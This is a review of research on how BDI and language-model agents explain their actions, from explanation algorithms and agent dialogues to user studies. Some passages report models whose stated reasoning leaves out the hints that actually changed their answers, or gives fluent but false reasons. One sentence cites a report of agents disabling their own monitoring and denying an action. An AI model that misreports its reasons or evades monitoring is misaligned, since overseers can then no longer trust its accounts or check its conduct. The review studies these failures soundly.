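Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a separate set of expectations for each user. That would solve the second problem if the robot also tracked who had heard each explanation. To handle the repetition, the robot would need to remember more than one action, and to handle its failure to move, it would need some idea of when the user expects it to act.

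The camera error is the hardest case. To handle it, the robot would have to estimate what the user believes, as in model reconciliation. Making the expected action depend on the robot's own beliefs wouldn't help, because the robot has the same belief as on the day the door really was closed.

### Deciding what to include

The second algorithm works out the content. It first collects the context conditions of the current plan and of the plans above it in the stack:

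Γ = ⋃ γ(π), for the current plan and every plan above it.

It then starts from the surprising action and looks for the first step that changes a condition in Γ. The explanation consists of Γ and the steps up to that point.

In the dishwasher case, Γ includes *dishwasherDoor(closed)*. Driving to the dishwasher doesn't change this condition, but the next step, opening the door, does. The robot can therefore explain that the door is closed and that it is driving there to open it. It leaves out the rest of the job, which fits the survey's finding that redundant actions made explanations slightly less useful.

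The written description of this algorithm includes the current plan's own condition, as above, but the published formula uses only the plans higher up. If the closed door is the condition of the plan for opening it, the formula would leave out the fact the user most needs.

Even the better version leaves out the fact that the robot can't open the door while holding a cup, unless the programmer wrote this into a context condition. Without that fact, the explanation won't help a user who can already see the closed door. Γ may also contain conditions that are true but obvious, such as the presence of used cups.

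Wang and colleagues implemented both algorithms in Jason, using a list of expected behaviour they had written in advance. The survey participants rated explanations that the researchers wrote, and no users have yet judged the ones the algorithms generate.

### Finding the point of disagreement

A robot that can't predict what its listener expects can ask her. In Dennis and Oren's dialogue, for example, neither party can see the other's trace, so they compare traces by asking and answering questions.

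The dialogue begins with a question about why the agent did or didn't do something at a certain time. A party explains an action by naming the plan that contained it, the choice of a plan by naming the beliefs in the plan's condition, and a belief by naming the observation or earlier plan that produced it. The other party can accept a claim, ask for the reason behind it, or sometimes make a competing claim.

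In their example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint and then to a place where it will drill for a sample. It makes the first move but not the second, and the dialogue goes as follows:

1. The human asks why the rover didn't make the second move at time 17.
2. The rover asks why the human thinks it should have.
3. The human names the plan that the rover should have selected at time 16. Its condition is that the rover is at the waypoint, has the goal of reaching the drilling site, and believes the terrain is safe.
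4. The rover asks why it should have selected that plan, and the human goes through the three beliefs. The rover agrees that it had been at the waypoint since time 14 and had had the goal since time 11.
5. The human thinks the rover had believed the terrain was safe since time 6. The rover replies that it stopped believing this at time 15.
6. The human asks why, and the rover answers that it observed unsafe terrain at that time.

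The human can ask no further questions, because the observation came from outside the program. The human now knows that they and the agent disagreed only about the terrain.

A dialogue can also end when one party doesn't have the plan that the other names, or when they rank two plans differently. These endings correspond to the mismatches in beliefs, plan libraries and preferences from the previous section. The rover doesn't need to identify the kind of mismatch in advance.

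Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends, because the questions keep leading back to earlier times and can't go back further than time 0. They also prove that if the two traces contain different actions at some time, there is a dialogue that finds the cause. But the rules allow many other dialogues, with long digressions about things both parties agree on, and Dennis and Oren chose their printed examples because they made sense to a reader. To avoid these digressions, they add a strategy in which a party asks "why" only about claims that contradict its own trace.

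A dialogue can find a disagreement without explaining it to the listener. In a second example, a robot inspects a nuclear waste store. It is due to inspect both the wall and the barrels, which have equal priority, and it chooses the barrels. The human asks why it didn't inspect the wall, and the dialogue ends when the human claims that the wall has priority. The robot now knows where they disagree, but it hasn't told the human that the priorities are equal. Dennis and Oren leave that message outside the dialogue, although it is the explanation the human wanted.

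The method also demands a lot of a human, who has no written trace to consult and would have to apply the program's rules without mistakes. Dennis and Oren acknowledge that people forget beliefs and overlook rules, and they leave handling such errors to future work. Their implementation used a program labelled "human" in place of a person, so both parties were programs.

### When the listener is another agent

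Two programs with stored traces come much closer to what this dialogue assumes. Winikoff and colleagues offer agents a simpler exchange of one question and one answer. They add AskWhy and TellWhy messages to KQML, a language for messages between agents.

An AskWhy message contains three items (x, t, f): a step x, the time t at which the other agent carried it out, and an optional foil f. The exchange works like this:

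1. The first agent sends AskWhy and suspends the intention that needs the answer. It can continue with its other intentions.
2. The second agent's explainer computes the explanatory factors from the trace.
3. The second agent returns the factors in a TellWhy message with the same identification number.
4. The first agent uses this number to find the suspended intention and resumes it.

An agent can also send TellWhy without being asked, and the receiver then simply stores the explanation.

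Suppose a second robot working alongside the cleaning robot asks it why it picked up garbage at time 2. The reply would include the cleaning robot's belief at that time that location r1 had garbage. The second robot could then remove r1 from the places it intends to check, but only if its programmer had written a plan for using such a reply, because Winikoff and colleagues do not specify what an agent does with an explanation.

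A machine listener doesn't need fluent English or a short list of factors. It could request the full list and pick out what it needs. In other ways, it needs more than a person does.

The two agents have to use the same names for things. The cleaning robot's answer includes the factors *take* and *ensure_pick_rec*. A person can guess roughly what these mean, but another agent can use them only if its program contains the same terms or a translation.

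They also need a common way to identify an event. A person can point at the robot and ask, "Why did you do that?", but an agent has to supply t, a position in the other agent's record of its own steps. If the asking agent noticed only that some garbage had disappeared, it would first have to find out which step removed the garbage and when.

The receiver must keep the sender's beliefs separate from its own. An ordinary Tell message in KQML updates the receiver's beliefs, but a TellWhy message reports what the sender believed at an earlier time. The cleaning robot may have been wrong about the garbage or removed it since. The second robot should therefore record that the cleaning robot believed there was garbage at r1, rather than that there is garbage there.

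A machine also needs an unambiguous reply when there is no explanation. If the second agent never carried out x at time t, the explainer returns an empty set. But the set could also be empty because the agent did x in response to a change in its beliefs, under a plan with no context condition and no goal. A person would ask what the empty reply meant. For a program, a separate reply meaning "I didn't do that" would be safer, like the special value in Winikoff and colleagues' earlier function.

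Finally, an agent may have good reasons not to answer. The rule for AskWhy doesn't check who is asking, so a competitor's robot could use it to learn an agent's goals and beliefs. Winfield and colleagues point out that transparency can conflict with security and privacy, and that a toy robot's explanations might reveal personal information about a child. A designer would have to decide which agents may ask and which factors each may receive.

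In their case study, Winikoff and colleagues sent the question directly to the explainer, without a second agent. The study shows that the explainer can compute an answer for AskWhy, but not yet that another agent can use it.

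## Agents whose decisions come from language models

A developer can look up the entries for the beliefs and plans that a BDI agent cites. A language model, a neural network that continues whatever text it receives, has no such entries. If someone asks it for a reason, it generates one the same way it generates any other text. How much of the explanation people can check depends on what the model's job was:

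| What the language model does | What people can check | What they check it against |
|---|---|---|
| It puts a BDI agent's explanation into words. | every reason in the sentence | the list of factors from the trace |
| It writes plans or beliefs for a BDI agent. | why the agent selected a plan, but not why the plan has these steps | the trace and the plan's context condition |
| It decides by itself, and someone asks it why. | what it did, and what information it had | a log of its actions and inputs |
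| | whether a stated reason made a difference | repeated runs with an altered input |

### Putting a BDI agent's reasons into words

ChatBDI, which Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando describe in *Let Me Talk to You!*, lets people talk to existing Jason agents without changing the agents' source code. A go-between agent first teaches the others to share their vocabulary and plans. When a user types a sentence, a language model translates it into a KQML message, using the closest term in the agent's vocabulary. The model also translates the agent's replies into English.

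A user can ask the beer-fetching robot how it handles the goal of its owner having a beer. The go-between requests the robot's plans for that goal and prompts the language model to describe them. The answer covers what the robot would do in various situations, but not why it refused a particular beer. To explain the refusal, the language model would need the factors behind it, which an explainer like AgentSpeaX can compute from a trace.

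Someone could then compare the wording with the factors. Suppose the factors are that Jo had money, that Ann was out, and that Jo preferred the shop to the kitchen. The model writes, "Ann was out, so I went to the shop, which is the best value." This leaves out the money and the kitchen, and it adds a reason that isn't among the factors and is false, since Jo finds the shop expensive.

Gatti and colleagues warn that a language model may distort what the agent meant, but they measured only the translation from English into KQML. On sentences from ten domains, the models identified the message type correctly 63.6% of the time on average and produced exactly the right content 25.2% of the time. The best models reached over 90% and 45%. The models were small and ran on a laptop, and some errors were only in capital letters or quotation marks.

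Weak translation from English into KQML still matters for explanation, because if the user's question is mistranslated, an explainer can faithfully answer a question the user didn't ask. It also rules out the otherwise attractive safeguard of translating each English explanation back into KQML and comparing it with the original.

### When the model writes the plans

A BDI agent normally fails at a goal if its library has no plan for it. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues have it ask a language model for one instead:

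1. The agent pauses the intention that needs the plan.
2. The software writes a prompt with the goal, the agent's beliefs and its available actions. The programmer has described in English what each of these means.
3. The language model returns one or more plans. It may invent new goals and beliefs but not new actions.
4. The software adds the plans to the library, and the agent continues.

In one example, an agent on a grid has to reach home, which it can't see yet. A good set of plans would have it stop if it is already home, move towards home if home is next to it, and otherwise move in a random free direction and try again. The last plan can include an invented goal, choosing a free direction, and the agent then requests another plan for that goal.

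Ciatto and colleagues ran this task five times with each of four models from 2025:

| Model | Runs in which the agent got home | Invented goals per run | Invented beliefs per run | Misused goals or beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Five runs are too few to rank the models, and newer ones would probably do better. The last column matters more for explanation. GPT-4.1 got the agent home in every run, but on average it used one existing goal per run in a way that didn't match the programmer's description. An explainer would report that goal by name, and the user would wrongly take it to mean what the programmer meant.

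An invented belief can mislead as well. Suppose the model writes a plan with the condition "not path_blocked", although no sensor ever reports a blocked path. BDI languages usually treat a statement as false if the agent has no record of it, so the condition always holds. The agent would truthfully report that it took the path because it had no belief that the path was blocked, and a listener would assume that it had checked.

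Winikoff and colleagues worry that generated plans lack a stable symbolic structure and so make an agent harder to trace. The agent may receive different plans for the same goal at different times, with different names for the subgoals, so nobody can draw its goal-plan tree in advance or write a dictionary that translates its terms into English. A single run is easier to explain, because once a plan is in the library, the interpreter selects it like any other and the trace can store its full text. The explainer can then report which condition held, but not why the plan has those steps. Handwritten plans have the same gap, but someone can ask the programmer about them.

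*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that language models only propose beliefs and plans, while the surrounding program adopts, monitors and revises them by explicit rules. For example, a rule could require a feasibility check or a person's approval before a proposed plan becomes an intention. An explanation can then also include why the agent accepted the plan.

Some designs also use a neural network to test a plan's context condition. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs and plans are English sentences and a language model checks whether the beliefs imply a plan's condition. If the belief is "Ann's door is open" and the condition is "Ann is available", the model might classify the condition as met. The trace would contain the belief, the condition and the result, but not the inference from the belief to the condition.

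### Does the written reasoning name what changed the answer?

Many agents now use a language model instead of a BDI program to make decisions. The model receives a task and a list of tools, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a record of the decision. To test whether it is, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

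*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Text hints were influential 10,276 times.

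Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models.

| Model | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
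| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases and the second procedure found one in 82.6%. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%, so the result depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young reports that a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues used less explicit hints and found rates of only 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

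Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning text. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation for part of it may be that the prompt asked only for a choice of answer, and a reply without reasons can't mention a hint.

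The models acknowledged hints about stolen answer keys more often than social ones, such as the claim about an earlier conversation (79.4% compared with 35.5%). Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A supervisor who relied on the written reasoning would therefore miss many influences that seemed harmless.

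Reasoning can mention a hint without affecting the answer, so other experiments alter the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into it and checks whether the model's continuation follows them. As the title suggests, the effect depends on the task's difficulty. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps and also examines the network's internal state to find where in the chain a step has the most influence.

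*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) instead looked at 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Apart from statements about what the answer was based on, the reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (96%) as in pairs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed with its answer. High similarity doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer, because changing a single sentence can reverse a conclusion. But if two nearly identical texts lead to opposite answers, a reader can't learn much from either about why the model answered as it did.

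### Asking the model afterwards

A user is more likely to ask "why did you do that?" once the agent has acted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked two Qwen models this question after adding a cue to the prompt. In one test, the prompt asked who was at fault in a personal dispute, and the cue was the user's own opinion. In the other, the prompt was an exam question, and the cue was a hint. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

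Unlike Young, they also included cases in which the cue matched the answer the model would have given without it. A good explanation mentions the cue if and only if it changed the answer. For comparison, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the same conversations and explained the answers.

| Who explains the answer | Named the user's opinion when it mattered / when it didn't | Named the exam hint when it mattered / when it didn't |
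|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% / 1% | 9% / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 84% / 82% | 59% / 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% / 0% | 38% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain itself | 61% / 31% | 70% / 29% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 100% / 100% | 90% / 43% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 100% / 100% | 91% / 36% |

Without training, the models hardly ever named the user's opinion. After training, the small model named it about as often when it made no difference as when it did, so its explanations were no more informative than before. The large model's explanations did become more informative. Opus named the user's opinion every time, so its perfect score in the cases where the opinion made a difference is meaningless.

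An agent might still have information about its own decisions that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict its own behaviour and, separately, the other's. The outside model predicted as well as the model itself, so the experiment found no sign of the privileged access that a BDI agent's explainer has. The result covers two small models and one kind of training, and earlier experiments on this question disagreed.

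### A fluent explanation that is false

Karvonen and colleagues also found false explanations that nobody had planted. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model always chose it and cited its fame in the written reasoning. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs, although it was just as famous.

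The same thing could happen to Jo. Suppose his agent is a language model and he asks it for a coffee. Its prompt lists the shop, Ann's office and the kitchen, in that order, with a description of the coffee at each. The agent orders from the shop and explains, "I wanted to get you the best coffee, and I believed the shop had it." The belief is true, the action serves the goal, and a BDI agent could have given the same explanation.

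To test it, a researcher changes the prompt and runs the agent 30 times with each version. The results here are invented:

| Version of the prompt | What the explanation predicts | Orders from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| original | the shop | 29 of 30 |
| the shop is last on the list | the shop, since its coffee is still the best | 6 of 30 |
| the shop is first, but Ann's coffee is described as the best | Ann's office | 27 of 30 |

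Both new predictions fail. The agent mostly orders from whichever place is at the top, and the quality of the coffee makes little difference. If Jo believes the explanation, he will wrongly expect the agent to switch when Ann buys better pods.

The order of the list is a cause of the choice, but it isn't a reason in Malle's sense, because nothing suggests the agent considered it. A truthful answer would be "I usually pick the first place on the list." A programmer could find such an ordering in a BDI program by reading the file.

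An explanation can also fail by leaving something out. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B described a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning covered plans for the story's geopolitics but didn't mention how to portray him. When the researchers replaced his name with a fictional one, the peace-seeking version appeared in only three responses. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had evidently overridden the request, and people couldn't have learned this from the reasoning.

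### Do such agents have beliefs and goals?

Some researchers would keep the vocabulary of beliefs and goals because it helps people predict what an agent will do. Baier and colleagues expect users to readily see systems that act over time as having minds, so explanations may have to refer to intentions and beliefs. Karvonen and colleagues don't defend this vocabulary, but they judge explanations by a similar standard, treating each as a claim about behaviour and asking whether it helps an observer predict what the model would do with a different prompt.

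By this standard, "it wanted the best coffee" is a bad summary of Jo's agent, while "it wants to finish the errand" might be a good one if the agent keeps trying other places when the shop is closed. Models' own explanations haven't done well so far. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, explanations from untrained models didn't help observers predict better than they could from the conversation alone. Explanations from trained models helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that Mayne and colleagues (2026) got better results with a simpler task, in which models explained how they classified rows of data.

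A more ambitious view is that beliefs and goals are states inside the network, which researchers could find by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. There is some evidence for such states. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model, studied by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), that represents a candidate for the final word of a rhyming couplet before it starts writing the second line. That looks a lot like an intention. In another case, a model that had worked out a sum itself relied on its own result rather than a calculator's wrong output, which looks like a belief.

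Such findings don't yet provide a method for explaining everyday decisions. Karvonen and colleagues gave an observer three tools for reading activations, and none improved its predictions about Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But descriptions from one of them, a natural-language autoencoder, stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The observer wasn't allowed to alter the activations, which would have tested more directly whether a state influences an action.

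Gatti and colleagues take the opposite view, that language models lack goals and intentions and so don't mean anything by what they say. They hold that the BDI agent supplies the intentions and the language model supplies only the words. They take this view from earlier literature and don't test it. If they are right, an explanation like "I wanted to get you the best coffee" wrongly attributes goals and intentions to a text generator.

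Explicit beliefs given to a language model don't necessarily explain what it writes. The system in *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) has a model generate several sets of beliefs, desires and intentions for a character in a conversation, picks one set at random and includes it in the prompt for the character's next line. A developer can look these beliefs up, as in a BDI agent. But a BDI interpreter can't select a plan whose condition fails, whereas a sentence in a language model's prompt may have no effect on its output. To find out whether a listed belief affected the line, someone would have to change the belief and run the model again.

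The predictive standard is currently the most useful of the three for explaining a particular action, because people can apply it without first determining what the network contains. But it supports only the claim that the agent behaves as if it wanted something. An agent that says "I did it because I wanted to" is also claiming that the want produced the action, which a summary of behaviour can't show.

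### What an action log can establish

A language-model agent's log can contain every tool it used, the inputs and results, the text it received and the times. People can use the log to check many of the agent's statements, such as a claim that it read a file before deleting it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had denied something it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A log can expose a false denial if the log is complete and the agent can't edit it.

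The log can also rule out some reasons. Suppose Jo's agent claims it avoided Ann's office because she had emailed to say she was out. If the agent opened the email only after ordering the coffee, the email can't have been its reason. If it opened the email first, the log shows only that the information was available. The agent may have ignored it and picked the first place on the list.

This is the main difference from the log of a BDI agent, which, as *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* notes, preserves the agent's earlier mental states along with its actions. A language-model agent's log may contain sentences such as "I believe Ann is out", but these are also model output, and the experiments above give good grounds for doubting that they always describe what caused the agent's actions.

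A log that stores the complete prompt, the exact model version and its settings is more useful, because someone can then rerun the decision with one thing changed. Debrief explained its simulated pilot's decisions in much the same way in 1994. The method takes more work with a language model, which may answer differently each time. Karvonen and colleagues therefore collected 30 responses for each version of a prompt when they needed reliable measurements. Investigating one behaviour involved five to 15 such changes and cost about one to two dollars, which is cheap for investigating an incident but too expensive for explaining every routine decision about coffee.

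Reruns show how often a change to the prompt affects the agent's choice, but they don't show why the agent made a particular choice on one occasion. Jo's agent still chose the shop in six of 30 runs when the shop was last on the list, so on any given day it might have chosen the shop regardless of the order. Someone also has to think of the right change to test, and if a change has no effect, that may only be because another part of the prompt would have led to the same choice.

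The model also has to remain available so that people can repeat a decision to find out why the agent made it. Young suspects that the DeepSeek-R1 he used through an online service may have differed from the version Chen and colleagues tested. If a provider updates or withdraws a model, the log still records what the agent did, but nobody can repeat the decision.

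## What user studies have measured

A user who hears why the household robot drove to the dishwasher first may like the explanation, understand the robot better, predict what it will do next time, or trust it more. Any one of these can happen without the others. A friendly explanation may please her and teach her nothing, while a dry list of beliefs may let her predict the next detour. Researchers therefore have to measure each outcome separately:

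| Outcome | A question that measures it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Which of these explanations do you prefer? | whether the explanation is true or useful |
| Understanding | Why did the robot go to the dishwasher first? | whether she can apply the reason to a new case |
| Prediction | What will the robot do if the door is already open? | whether she will rely on the robot when she should |
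| Well-placed trust | Would you let this robot load your best glasses? (asked about a good robot and a bad one) | which part of the explanation helped |

Researchers on BDI agents have mostly measured how much people like the explanations. Some have also asked about understanding, but usually by having people rate their own understanding rather than by testing it.

### Which reasons people like

In the pancake study by Broekens and colleagues, ten people judged each of the three short rules (nearest goal, enabling belief or next step) by rating how useful and natural its explanations of 11 actions were. The nearest-goal rule was rated slightly higher on average, but the next-step rule was rated higher for three of the actions. With so few people judging each rule, a few unusual raters could have shifted the results.

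None of the three rules includes a preference. In a 2018 survey, Winikoff and colleagues tested explanations that did. They recruited 109 people online, described the coffee scenario, and told each person which of the three places the agent had chosen. The participants then ranked five explanations:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Preference and beliefs | This is the best coffee available, and I had no money. |
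| Vague preference | This is the best coffee available. |
| Specific preference | This coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. |
| Beliefs | I had no money, and Ann was in. |
| Goal and enabling belief | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in. |

People ranked the first and third explanations above the others. The vague preference came last, except among people whose agent had gone to the shop, which did have the best coffee. In two of the three groups, people also liked the specific preference alone less than the version that combined a preference with beliefs. The goal with its enabling belief, the kind of explanation Harbers had proposed, did worse than both, probably because it doesn't mention the places the agent rejected.

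Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, then tried to separate the effects of the ingredients. They asked 74 people to imagine that a phone assistant called SAM had bought them a bus ticket, although they usually walked or cycled home. The participants ranked five explanations with different ingredients:

| Ingredients | Place in the ranking |
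|---|---|
| valuings and beliefs | first |
| valuings, beliefs, desires and a link | joint second |
| valuings | joint second |
| beliefs | joint last |
| beliefs and desires | joint last |

According to the study's statistical model, the odds that people would prefer an explanation were 11 times as high if it included a valuing, 2.3 times as high if it included a belief and 1.7 times as high if it included a desire. The odds were 69% lower if it included a link to a later step. The difference between the effects of beliefs and desires could have been due to chance.

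The figure of 11 is probably too high. The top explanation differs from the one with beliefs alone only in its valuings. On the study's log-odds scale, these two explanations have estimates of 0.475 and −1.077, and

e^(0.475 + 1.077) ≈ 4.7.

Five explanations give exactly enough comparisons to estimate four ingredients, so the two calculations should agree. Valuings are the most popular ingredient in both.

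It is less clear why people liked these explanations. SAM's valuing was that the bus was the fastest way home and that SAM believed speed mattered most to the user. Participants may have liked hearing the comparison, or hearing that the assistant had considered their wishes. People might be less receptive to a household robot that explains its own preference for not setting cups down.

The result for links is weaker. Only one of the five explanations contained a link, and it was also the longest. That link, that SAM had bought a ticket so that the user could take the bus, was easy to guess. The household robot's link is much less obvious: it opens the dishwasher now because its gripper will be full later. Participants in one of Harbers's firefighting studies also seldom chose links, so people may really dislike them, but Winikoff and Sidorenko sensibly advise against excluding links until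 someone has tested them further.

The same ranking is evidence that shorter explanations are not always better. The favourite was intermediate in length, and the explanation that contained only beliefs tied for last.

### Why studies disagree about goals

Some studies have found that people prefer to hear the agent's goal, and others that they prefer to hear a belief. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, tested 19 children with diabetes and 19 parents. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help a fictional boy called Jimmy, such as telling him to take dextrose when his blood sugar was low. It then explained each action with a goal and with a belief. For the dextrose, the goal was that it wanted to teach Jimmy how to cope with low blood sugar, and the belief was that Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct it. Participants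 chose the explanation that better helped them understand the action.

In Kaptein's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (2020), both children and adults usually chose the goal. The median was six of the nine actions (67%) for children and seven (78%) for adults. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042). Kaptein suggests that adults want to know the purpose of what someone teaches them, while children may be more willing to take the robot's perspective, but the study didn't test either idea.

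Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, found no such preference in a much larger survey. They showed 468 people in the UK 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation, and asked how useful the explanation was for understanding the action. Each person saw seven explanations of each kind. Dividing the median totals by seven gives these ratings:

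| Explanation | Median rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 6.0 |
| Belief | 5.4 |
| Goal | 5.1 |
| The action restated | 2.9 |

Beliefs and goals did not differ significantly in this comparison. Beliefs did rate significantly higher after Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's rating for the restated action from their other ratings. But subtracting the same number from two scores can't change which is higher. The difference probably became significant because the test now compared three kinds of explanation instead of four, so any advantage beliefs have here is small.

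One proposed reason for the disagreement is that participants differed in expertise. Harbers and her co-workers compared three earlier studies and found that firefighting experts preferred goals, while people without firefighting experience preferred beliefs. People judging the pancake robot, who all knew how to cook, also preferred goals. Kaptein points out that his participants fit this pattern, since they all lived with diabetes. Someone who knows the domain can work out the circumstances herself and may only need to know which goal the agent is pursuing.

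The household survey fits less well, because kitchens are at least as familiar to people as pancakes, yet goals had no advantage there. Winikoff and Sidorenko also describe the firefighting results for laypeople as more mixed. Laypeople responded well to goals, but preferred beliefs when the agent had picked one of several options.

How much the action already reveals may explain more of the results. Kopecka and colleagues cite Malle's observation that desires are easier than beliefs to infer from behaviour. If a robot has prepared a meal, its owner can guess that it wanted to feed her, so she learns more from hearing that her usual mealtime was near. If a robot tells Jimmy to take dextrose, it could be treating him or teaching him, and hearing its goal would tell him which. This would also explain why participants in the survey by Wang and colleagues had so little use for the high-level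 goal, which was their own order to the robot. For each action, a designer could leave out whichever reason the listener can already infer.

Combining a goal and a belief avoids having to choose between them, and 64% of the people in the household survey rated the combination at least as high as any other explanation. But it tied for last in the study about SAM. The two results are compatible because the household survey tested only four simple explanations, none of which were valuings. An explanation that compared the robot's options might have done better than all four.

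Ratings of usefulness also partly reflect how people feel about the robot. Participants who liked the household robot gave higher ratings to every kind of explanation, including the one that only repeated the action. That explanation gave no reason for the action, so its higher ratings can't have come from anything participants learned.

### Explanations during a shared task

If explanations help people understand an agent, they should also help them work with it. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, tested this with 16 people, who each teamed up with a BDI agent in a simple computer game. Each pair had to find coloured blocks in a set of rooms and deliver them in a fixed order. The players couldn't see each other, so they had to coordinate by message.

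Everyone played twice. In one session, the agent reported only what it saw and did, such as going to Room C1. In the other, it added its goal, such as going to a room to search for an orange block. The results were as follows:

| Measure | With goals | Without goals | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds | 0.95 |
| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (out of 7) | 6.1 | 5.1 | 0.03 |
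| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (out of 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 | 0.65 |
| People who thought the amount of information was right | 15 of 16 | 6 of 16 | – |

People liked being told the agent's goals and felt better informed, but the teams were no faster. Harbers and colleagues suggest that reading the longer messages may have taken as much time as it saved, and that the task may have been simple enough for people to work out the agent's goals from its actions. Many participants also assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, and since it did, there was no mistaken expectation for an explanation to correct.

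Several of the players' ratings of how well they and the agent had done correlated negatively (about −0.5) with the team's actual performance, which Harbers and colleagues call surprising. However, they measured performance by completion time and don't state whether they reversed the times before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, a negative correlation would mean that players were fairly good judges, because better teams have shorter times.

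Kaptein describes a longer study in which children followed a virtual robot's suggestions more often when it didn't explain them, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The robot was part of an app that helped 48 children aged 6 to 14 to manage their diabetes over two and a half to three months. It suggested activities, such as watching a video. Each child switched between three conditions, in which the robot gave a goal ("I want you to learn…"), put the same goal in emotional terms ("It would make me happy if you learn…"), or gave no explanation.

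The emotional wording made no measurable difference, although another of Kaptein's experiments showed that people themselves refer to emotions when they explain what a robot did.

This may be partly because the software picked at random which learning goal to mention. An activity usually served several goals, so a child could hear one that had little to do with why the activity was a good choice that day. Winikoff reports that the researchers also raised the possibility that children were less inclined to follow a suggestion when the explanation covered something they already knew. If so, the explanation may have worked. A child who skips a video about a topic she has mastered is making a better decision than one who watches it because the robot told her to, but counting how many suggestions people follow can't distinguish good refusals from bad ones.

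### A full answer, a contrastive answer or none

In his 2026 experiment, Winikoff randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Most of the earlier surveys had no group without explanations. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. They rated their trust in each system and judged whether it had done the right thing in each scenario. At the end, they all saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and chose which they preferred.

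He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, about 35 per group. He removed 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers to a short and a long set of trust questions disagreed. The second filter removes careless answers, but it also selects people by the same trust ratings that the experiment compares.

The groups had these median levels of trust, out of 5:

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
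|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

Another passage of the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but the order of the three groups is the same. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.04). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation.

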